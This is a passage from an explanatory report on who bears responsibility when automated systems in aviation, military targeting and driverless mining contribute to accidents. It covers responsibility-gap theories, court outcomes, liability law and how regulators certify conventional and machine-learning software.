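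Suppose two aircraft are on course to collide and will be safe only if one climbs and the other descends. If both crews choose at the same moment and both climb, there is a responsibility gap. Neither crew is responsible under this definition, because descending would not have guaranteed safety when the other crew might have descended too. If aircraft A chooses first and B knows the choice, B can always do the opposite, so B alone is responsible for a collision. The coordination message between TCAS units creates this kind of order, and Jiang and Naumov say that give-way rules at road junctions do the same.

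Under the definition, if a missile launches only when two officers both turn a key, both are responsible, because either could have prevented the launch. But if it takes two officers to stop a launch and neither acts, neither is responsible, because neither could have stopped it alone. Letting any one person stop the machine, as with the emergency stop on a mine truck, avoids this gap in responsibility, though each person may expect someone else to act.

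*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), by the same researchers, adds second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible. If nobody updates a mine's map because the manager never assigned the job, the manager is responsible at the second order. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in a known sequence, someone is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of people.

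This result is reassuring, but it depends on people knowing every earlier choice, and in accidents they often don't. The sailors on the *Gettysburg* didn't know that their IFF had failed. Under the definition, the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen are responsible because they could have prevented the collision by climbing, regardless of the contradictory instructions they received. The requirement to guarantee prevention is also too lenient toward negligent people. An official who could have cut the risk of a shootdown by 99%, but not to zero, would bear no responsibility.

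Checking a large organisation for gaps would also be difficult. Thirty yes-or-no decisions already give about a billion combinations, and Jiang and Naumov prove that the general problem is extremely hard for computers (Π₃-complete, in complexity theory).

### A claimed impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga reach a more dramatic conclusion, that nobody can fairly allocate responsibility once machines become autonomous enough. They require any fair allocation to meet four conditions:

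1. Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share is larger than some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and machines form a loop, each reacting to the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve by the proportion of its beliefs that the supervisor can't infer. If the least autonomous machine in the loop scores Λ, they argue, nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. With *n* members, the shares can therefore add up to at most

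*n* × (1 − Λ)

The total responsibility that the members can bear falls below 100% when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. At Λ = 0.7, each member can bear at most 30%, so together they can bear at most 90%, and nobody can bear the remaining 10%.

The arithmetic is right, but most of the problems come from the conditions. Suppose three people run a dangerous junction with no autonomous machine, and each could foresee a 1% chance of a fatal collision. The second condition limits each person's responsibility to 1%, so at least 97% is left over. Yet people who knowingly run a 1% risk of killing someone can be fully to blame if someone dies. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result only by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 100% whenever autonomy is below the threshold, which is not true of rare accidents. And since several people can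 each be fully responsible, there is little reason to make the shares add up to 100%.

The limit on foresight is also doubtful. The result can be almost certain even when a machine's reasoning is completely hidden from its supervisor. For example, if someone sends a truck with worn brakes down an icy ramp, it will almost certainly crash.

The theorem's assumptions don't appear to hold in these sectors. The theorem doesn't apply to systems in which information flows only one way, which roughly describes a conflict alert. TCAS and driverless trucks form loops with people, because each reacts to the other. But these machines follow approved rules and mostly do what a supervisor would accept, so they would probably score low on autonomy. SMART should also score low, because its recommendations need a manager's approval. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem only on randomly generated systems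 and acknowledge that nobody has yet estimated autonomy scores for real systems.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) presents a simpler model that fits military targeting better, although it is about people approving AI-generated software. It describes a responsibility vacuum as a decision that nobody has both the authority to approve and the capacity to understand. This happens when decisions arrive much faster than people can check them, so approval becomes a formality. Adding automated checks can make matters worse, because reviewers start looking at whether the checks passed instead of at the work itself.

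With Maven's help, US forces hit a thousand targets in a day, or about 42 an hour. If a proper check takes one person an hour, 42 people would have to be checking at all times. With ten people, each check could last only about 14 minutes, though each approval would still carry someone's name. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend assigning responsibility for whole batches of decisions, or for the system, when individual approval no longer means much. Whoever decided how many targets to approve each day and how many people would check them could also have chosen a slower pace.

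## Who has been blamed, punished or made to pay?

In the best-known aviation cases, courts have convicted companies and managers more often than the staff on duty, but many of the staff on duty had died in the accident. Passengers' families can usually get compensation from an airline, a manufacturer or a government, while the families of missile victims mostly depend on what a government chooses to pay. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted over a driverless mine truck.

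### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident.

One of Elish's two main examples is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators listed the crew's responses, training and the cockpit's feedback among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story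 that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Elish doesn't think crumple zones always form. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer because inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. The argument is about public blame rather than legal liability, and a few sets of headlines are too little evidence to judge how common the pattern is.

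*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) examines American lawsuits over autopilots. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind an airliner, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, the plaintiffs argued that the crew had switched the autopilot off by accident because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because the court counted the manual's warning about the switch as a guard. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, and Elish and Hwang conclude that this applies even when the pilot acts on false information from the autopilot.

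They also report that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers, but their only source for this is two aviation lawyers, and the cases they discuss had more mixed results. An appeal court upheld a jury verdict against the aircraft maker Piper. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, an appeal court ruled that the airline had to prove it could not have prevented an autopilot malfunction that injured a passenger. In most of these cases, the airline pays for its pilot's mistakes, so the pilot may be blamed without having to pay damages.

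### What happened after the accidents

| Accident | People on duty | Managers, companies and governments |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | No discipline; some later received medals | Courts dismissed the families' suits; the US paid without admitting liability |
| Near-collision over Japan, 2001 | Courts convicted two controllers | No convictions |
| Überlingen, 2002 | A bereaved father killed the controller before the trial | A court convicted four managers; another held Germany responsible |
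| Air France 447, 2009 | Pilots died | An appeal court convicted the airline and Airbus; both plan to appeal |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots died | Boeing paid penalties and compensation; the US dropped its criminal charge |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The Navy relieved the captain | The Navy redacted its other findings on accountability |
| Washington, 2025 | Both flight crews died | The US government admitted liability |
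| Driverless trucks in Western Australia | No known prosecution | No known prosecution |

The Japanese case resembles Überlingen, except that nobody died. In January 2001 a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS, the cockpit collision avoidance system, instructed that flight's captain to climb, but he obeyed the controller. The aircraft missed each other by a little over 100 metres, and the last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. A Tokyo court acquitted the trainee and the supervising controller in 2006. In 2008 a higher court convicted both and gave them suspended sentences, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2010. The captain's decision to ignore TCAS did not excuse them, partly because the rules at the time did not clearly give TCAS priority.

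After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court gave three managers at Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich control centre, suspended one-year sentences and fined a fourth, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. None had been working that night, and they blamed the controllers' unprofessional conduct. The judge said they could not excuse themselves with the idea that "another person could have prevented the disaster". The court thought a second controller on duty could have prevented the collision, and it acquitted four other employees, Swissinfo reports.

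A German court found Germany responsible because the country had never validly transferred control of that airspace to Switzerland, a reason unrelated to staffing or TCAS, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006).

A lower court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023 over the 2009 Atlantic crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), but in May 2026 the Paris appeal court found them "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Together the fines come to about €2,000 for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported. The ruling came almost 17 years after the crash and contradicts the early headlines about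 the pilots.

Boeing's criminal case ended without a trial. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution, decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and then negotiated a new one. According to Fortune (2025), Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion under the new deal, covering fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant.

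Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that the deal to dismiss Boeing's criminal case "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but said he had no authority to reject it, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026). The Fifth Circuit left the dismissal in place in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The court's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS, which is an odd description because Boeing had admitted misleading its regulator about those changes. The government prosecuted only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

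In the Washington collision, the government admitted in court that it had breached its duty of care (Insurance Journal's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River*, 2025). American Airlines, whose regional affiliate flew the jet, argued that the families should sue the government instead. The government said the Army pilots had failed to watch for and avoid the jet (Legal Newsline's *Judge on D.C. mid-air crash cases tells lawyers to shut up*), but the accident investigators had listed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first among the causes.

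The law may help explain this difference. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not for how officials use their discretion. A pilot's lapse is therefore easier to sue over than a policy about routes, which gives lawyers on both sides a reason to focus on the people on duty. *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the airlines have since settled their claims that the government should share their costs. A judge set the families' trial for April 2027 (*Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster*, The Independent).

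The convictions of managers and companies are weak evidence against Elish, because the operators in those cases were dead by the time of the trials and could not be prosecuted. In Japan everyone survived, and the courts convicted the two controllers. Elish's article opens with a 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that operators who survive are at greater risk of punishment than the table implies.

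### When software makes the decision

Software can't pay compensation or go to prison, so the law has to connect its decisions to a person or company. Negligence, strict product liability and statutory duty each do this differently.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced the test to a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

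cost of the precaution < probability of the harm it prevents × size of that harm

Suppose checking a mine's digital map every day costs $30,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 million collision from 1% to 0.2%. The check saves an average of $80,000 a year (0.8% of $10 million), which is more than it costs, so a mine that skips it is negligent. Courts rarely have figures this precise, but the comparison shows why a designer can be negligent without foreseeing the particular accident.

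The victim normally has to prove what somebody did wrong, which is difficult when the mistake may be in old code that only the manufacturer can inspect. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) considers res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that could help. It allows a court to infer negligence from an accident if accidents of that kind don't normally happen when people take care. The company can still rebut the inference by showing that it was careful. *Nelson* worked in much the same way, and the approach seems fair when the company holds the software logs.

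Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The parties then argue about what counts as a defect. Software that fails to follow its specification is clearly defective. The mine trucks that moved off in 2019 as workers were about to board followed their rules, so an injured worker would have had to show that the rules were unsafe. A wrong map drawn by the mine's planner might not count as a defect in the truck.

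The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive partly to deal with software. The new version applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the same date by which member states must write it into national law. It makes several changes that matter here:

- Software counts as a product, including AI and programs that run remotely.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises from a later update, or from what the software learns, while the product remains under its control.
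- A court can order a company to disclose evidence.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely.

These rules would make the hidden-code problem much easier for an injured person to overcome. But aircraft and trucks already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software, and airliners can fly for decades. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for business, so a mine could not use it to claim for a wrecked truck. A companion proposal would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

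Other laws make a particular party responsible whatever the cause. The Montreal Convention, a treaty covering international flights, makes the airline liable for up to about $200,000 in proven losses for each passenger killed or injured in an accident, even if the airline did nothing wrong. The airline can avoid paying more than that if it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. When Britain's flight planning system failed in 2023, airlines had to look after and rebook stranded passengers, although they had not caused the failure. Passengers don't have to work out which computer went wrong, and the airline can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

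### The mine operator's duty

Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020*, in force since 2022, requires a business to protect its workers and others so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty is the same whether a person or a computer drives the truck. A mining company can't transfer this duty to the truck's manufacturer by contract, although designers, manufacturers and suppliers also have their own duties. The company's senior officers must take reasonable steps to make sure it complies.

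Prosecutors can bring a case under the Act even if no one was hurt. If a similar restart happened today, they could argue that the mine should have required a check around stopped trucks after a network failure. They would have to prove that the check was reasonably practicable, which depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the mine knew or should have known, and what the check would cost. The regulator has published its account of the 2019 restart, so another mine would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

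The driverless truck accidents in 2014 and 2019 happened under an older mining law that put a similar duty on employers. There appear to have been no prosecutions, but that doesn't show that the mines complied with the law. Few people were hurt, and a regulator may achieve more by publishing what went wrong than through a long trial over software. Such cases may also be hard to prove.

Workers must also take reasonable care, so a mine worker could become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure of the automated system. A water cart driver who strays into a driverless truck's path, as at Jimblebar in 2014, is easy to blame. But the driver's mistake does not cancel the mine operator's own duty, which makes it harder to blame the driver alone.

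### Why victims of weapons have the weakest claims

People generally can't sue a government unless it consents. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, the United States consents to suits over many kinds of negligence within the country, but not over combat in wartime or harm that arises in a foreign country. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that American soldiers also can't use the Act for injuries connected with their service. The families of the soldiers who died when a Patriot battery missed a Scud at Dhahran therefore had no realistic claim against the Army.

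Families of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States for operating the ship negligently, and the companies behind its Aegis combat system for defective design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of both claims. Although Congress had not declared war on Iran, the court treated the fighting as wartime combat. It held that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force at, even if it has mistaken who they are. It reasoned that letting the families sue the contractors would impose that duty indirectly. An earlier suit against the government and 12 contractors, *Nejad v. United States*, had also failed.

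Iran had separately taken the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In 1996 the United States settled, paying the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. It paid $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. By comparison, an American jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of one victim of the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash (Wood, *Ill. Jury Awards $49.5M To Ethiopian Air Victim's Family*, 2026). Another jury awarded $29 million to a second family (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). The larger award is about 80 times the *Vincennes* payment for a wage earner, even after doubling that payment for inflation. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018) notes that the United States has never formally apologised.

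Manufacturers of weapons have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and the pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The military's contract required it to open outwards. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), *Boyle* protects a contractor from a design claim if:

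1. the government approved precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the contractor warned the government about the dangers the specifications entailed.

If the Navy approved the exact layout of the Aegis displays, for example, the manufacturer could use this defence against a complaint that the displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing. The defence would be weaker for Patriot's clock error if the Army's specifications left the arithmetic to the contractor. Raytheon said publicly after the 2003 Patriot shootdowns that its system had performed as designed. A contractor that can say this may also have a legal defence, but it still has to show that the government chose that design and knew the dangers.

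The law is less clear when a weapon departs from its design. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes courts struggling to decide whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), the families of Marines killed by an American Maverick missile sued its manufacturer, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the case. Secrecy can also be enough to end a suit. Families of sailors who died on the USS *Stark* sued companies involved in its automatic gun, but in *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992) an appeal court upheld the dismissal because a trial would have risked exposing state secrets.

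The ruling in *Hencely* may help some future victims sue. A Taliban operative working for the military contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had supervised him poorly, contrary to the Army's instructions. Lower courts blocked an injured soldier's suit because it arose from combat, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, since the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. By the same reasoning, a contractor would have a weaker defence if its targeting software departed from what the military had approved. The ruling would help victims much less if the software did what the military wanted, and it does not change the government's own immunity.

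### Blame and learning

The threat of punishment can discourage people from reporting mistakes, so some aviation rules protect people who report them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting people who report aviation incidents. Its air traffic control company then received 980 reports in a year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists. The number of incidents can't have risen that much in a year, so most of the additional reports must have been about events that people would previously have kept quiet about or had no easy way to report.

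The international controllers' federation objected to the Japanese convictions because a controller who may go to prison for confusing two flight numbers has good reason not to report the same mistake when it causes no harm. Others then lose the chance to learn that the two numbers are easy to confuse.

Critics of protected reporting worry that it replaces accountability with data that nobody has to act on. Their best example is the midair collision in Washington. Investigators found that nearby helicopters had triggered at least one TCAS instruction a month to airliners near Reagan National between 2011 and 2024. The FAA had plenty of information, and *FAA's Failure to Act on Safety Risks Blamed for Midair Collision* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the investigators blamed the agency's failure to monitor and act on the risks. Confidentiality can also keep bereaved families from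 learning what an organisation knew. And somebody still has to decide which mistakes are honest and which are reckless, and employers may decide in their own favour.

Most of these objections concern what organisations do with reports, so they do not justify punishing the people who file them. The law can protect a controller who reports a near miss and still hold managers responsible for ignoring it. The Skyguide verdicts came close to this approach, because managers had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. The US government's admission over the Washington collision did not come close, to the extent that it rested on the Army pilots' failure to see the jet.

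## How is automation judged safe enough in aviation?

Aviation regulators, unlike courts, have to judge automation before it has hurt anyone. For aircraft systems, the worse a failure would be, the rarer the manufacturer must show it to be. For air traffic control systems on the ground, the organisation that runs them argues that each change is safe. Both methods depend on people writing down in advance what a system should do. With machine learning, much of that comes from data, and regulators are still working out what to accept from such systems.

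### From severity to probability

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft's systems do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and grade the effect. The grade determines how often the failure may happen and how rigorously programmers must develop the software. FAA and European guidance uses roughly these figures:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
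|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

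The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number the guidance admits is arbitrary, and divided the risk equally among them:

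1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

If an airline group flew 1,000 aircraft for 3,000 hours a year each, a failure exactly at the limit would happen about once in 333 years. If the aircraft had 100 possible types of failure, each at that limit, the group would lose an aircraft about every three years.

Pilots flying in cloud can soon lose control without a display that shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. Losing every such display is therefore catastrophic, and the target is at most one such loss in a billion flight hours. If each display fails once in 10,000 flight hours and failures are independent, two displays fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Three fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours, which is well within the target.

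A common-cause failure would undo this, as it did with the two British flight planning computers. If one failure in 1,000 disables all three displays, for example because they share a power supply, the probability of losing them all becomes

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

which is a hundred times too high. The designers therefore give the standby display its own power and sensors. For catastrophic failures there is also a separate rule that no single failure may cause one, however unlikely it is.

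Software has no permitted failure rate because a programming mistake is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, rather than developing through wear. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore prescribes how carefully people must work. It sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the brakes on top of the wings should rise only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed them, the tests must include the case where both conditions hold and the two cases where only one does.

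The manufacturer writes the safety assessments and runs most of the tests. In the United States, the FAA can authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to certify that parts of the design comply with the rules. The FAA decides which parts to check itself, and it issues the final approval, called a type certificate. European regulators also rely heavily on approved manufacturers.

### The rating Boeing gave MCAS

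The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process before two crashes, less than five months apart, killed 346 people. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added the MCAS software, which pushed the nose down by moving the tailplane. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading.

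In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a report on the assumptions behind Boeing's assessment. Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't, and had rated this "major" for normal flight. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the tailplane's motor.

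Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tailplane as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and height, so the pilots had to deal with several alarms at once, which the test pilots did not. The House of Representatives' transport committee added in a 2020 report that Boeing had assumed a reaction time of four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

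The assumption had some basis. On the evening before the first accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely, though they had help from a third pilot in the cockpit. In the second accident, the pilots also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tailplane.

The "major" rating made the single sensor acceptable. A sensor that gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours would just meet the target for a major failure, but would miss the hazardous target by a factor of 100 and the catastrophic target by a factor of 10,000. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design however reliable the sensor was, because one failure would have been enough to cause the accident. The mistake was in the severity rating, which rested on a judgement about people,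 so the probability calculations could not correct it.

During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tailplane at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments to reflect such changes. Different parts of the FAA had also received information about MCAS in fragments, so nobody there could easily see its full effect.

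A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who were working under the FAA's authority. The panel found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of those employees. It did not conclude that delegation was unsafe in itself, as long as the FAA stayed involved. In this case, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel's view seems right, because the FAA could never employ enough engineers to repeat all of a manufacturer's work, but it could have checked the few assumptions on which a safety rating depended.

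After the first accident, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

The corrected MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. A month later, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and allows penalties for pressuring employees who do the FAA's work. For critical design features, the FAA must now check the assumptions about pilots before it delegates approval.

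In 2024 the FAA also added the ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic to its general rule on aircraft systems. That change alone would not have stopped MCAS, because Boeing had not rated the failure catastrophic. The check on human assumptions is the more useful reform. Manufacturers still write the assessments, and the FAA has gradually returned some powers to Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built MAX aircraft, which the FAA had taken over in 2019.

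### Safety cases on the ground

Setting a failure rate per flight hour is harder for ground systems, because the same software can be safe at a quiet centre and dangerous at a busy one. If a controller's radar display freezes, the result depends on how many aircraft are in the area, whether the controller notices, and whether there is another display.

Air traffic control providers often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. For a new radar display, the main claim might be that controllers at one centre can still keep aircraft apart. Supporting claims could be that the display shows the right positions, that controllers notice when it freezes, and that they can switch to the old display in time. Test results would support the first of these, and simulator exercises would support the other two.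 The case would also state its limits, such as the maximum number of aircraft per controller.

Software has its own standard, called DO-278A in the United States and ED-109A in Europe. It resembles the aircraft standard but has six levels, from AL1 for the most critical software to AL6 for software with no effect on safety. It also has more detail on off-the-shelf products and on local data, such as maps and alert thresholds, which can make correct software behave wrongly.

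The provider must assess each change before making it, including changes to equipment, procedures and airspace. In Britain and the European Union, the provider's managers approve the assessment and notify the regulator, which decides whether to review it before the change is made. The EU has also begun to move some checks from the provider to the equipment's designer. Under rules adopted in 2023, its aviation regulator, EASA, certifies equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft, while manufacturers can declare that some less critical equipment complies. EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) covered proposed guidance to make assessments of changes more consistent and proportionate.

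In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it. Its Air Traffic Organization writes the safety assessments, and a separate FAA office oversees the organisation and must approve the precautions for high-risk hazards. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026) separates accepting a risk from approving the safety document. It also provides for monitoring after a change, including steps to take if the remaining risk is higher than predicted. Such monitoring is better than treating approval as permanent, but the people who want the change and the people who check it work for the same agency.

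A safety process triggered by a change can also miss a danger that grows without one, like the danger on the helicopter route in Washington. A safety case could catch this, but only if somebody regularly compared its assumptions with actual traffic and acted on the result.

When the British flight planning system failed in 2023, it stopped without endangering any aircraft, so the main safety argument held. The failure exposed a different limit of such arguments, which can show that a system fails safely without showing that passengers will reach their destinations.

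### Why learned software doesn't fit

Conventional aviation software starts with written requirements. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also look for code that isn't linked to any requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes why this process doesn't work for machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for aerospace manufacturers, which want a workable way to get such systems approved.

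Developers can require a neural network to find the runway in a camera image, but they can't write down every combination of pixels that counts as a runway. The network learns these from examples and stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers called weights. No single weight corresponds to "runway" or to a line in the requirements, so an inspector can't trace a requirement to specific weights.

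Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. If tests of a conventional program never run the instructions for landing in fog, the coverage figure shows the gap. But a neural network uses nearly all of its parts to process every image, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The network could pass that test on a sunny image and still fail in fog.

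The training data has to serve as part of the network's requirements. If it contains no snow-covered runways, the network's behaviour in snow is largely unknown, even if its developers never intended to exclude snow. The trained network's answers can also change slightly when developers move it from powerful computers on the ground to smaller ones in the aircraft, because the arithmetic can differ.

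Once developers stop training the network, it still normally gives the same output for the same input. Written requirements don't guarantee safety, since MCAS was conventional software that largely did what its designers had specified. But a reviewer who had read that MCAS relied on one sensor could have objected, while a million weights may contain no equivalent statement for a reviewer to question.

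Some developers put a conventional program around the network to limit what it can do. The program might ignore a runway position that disagrees with satellite navigation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during flight and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

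### Europe's levels and proposed rules

EASA has gone furthest in writing general rules. EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship with the person using it:

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorting old maintenance records |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting a cruising height to a pilot |
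| 2 | Cooperates with a person and can decide or act under that person's oversight | Adjusting a route while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flying a drone with nobody watching |

These levels describe authority and are a poor guide to danger. A level 1 tool that fails to warn a controller of a conflict could contribute to a collision, while a level 3 drone that fails over an empty field might harm nobody, so the severity of a failure still matters. EASA also accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and wants applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a test that would have been useful for Boeing's assumption about pilots.

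EASA's approach to machine learning, called learning assurance, adds further checks to the usual ones. Developers must show that their data represents the conditions in which the system will work, keep training and test data separate, and estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs. They must also show that the model still works properly once installed on the aircraft's computer. These requirements suit machine learning, but performance on new inputs is difficult to estimate, and EASA has funded research on how to do it.

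None of this was binding yet in late 2026. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and allowed three months for comments. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from fixed data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). As of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). EASA plans to amend rules including those for air traffic management, ground equipment and controllers' licences, so the new requirements should eventually apply on the ground as well as in the air.

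Level 3 is further behind. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers it for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The consultation ended on 12 August. The guidance explains what EASA expects of applicants but does not have the force of a regulation.

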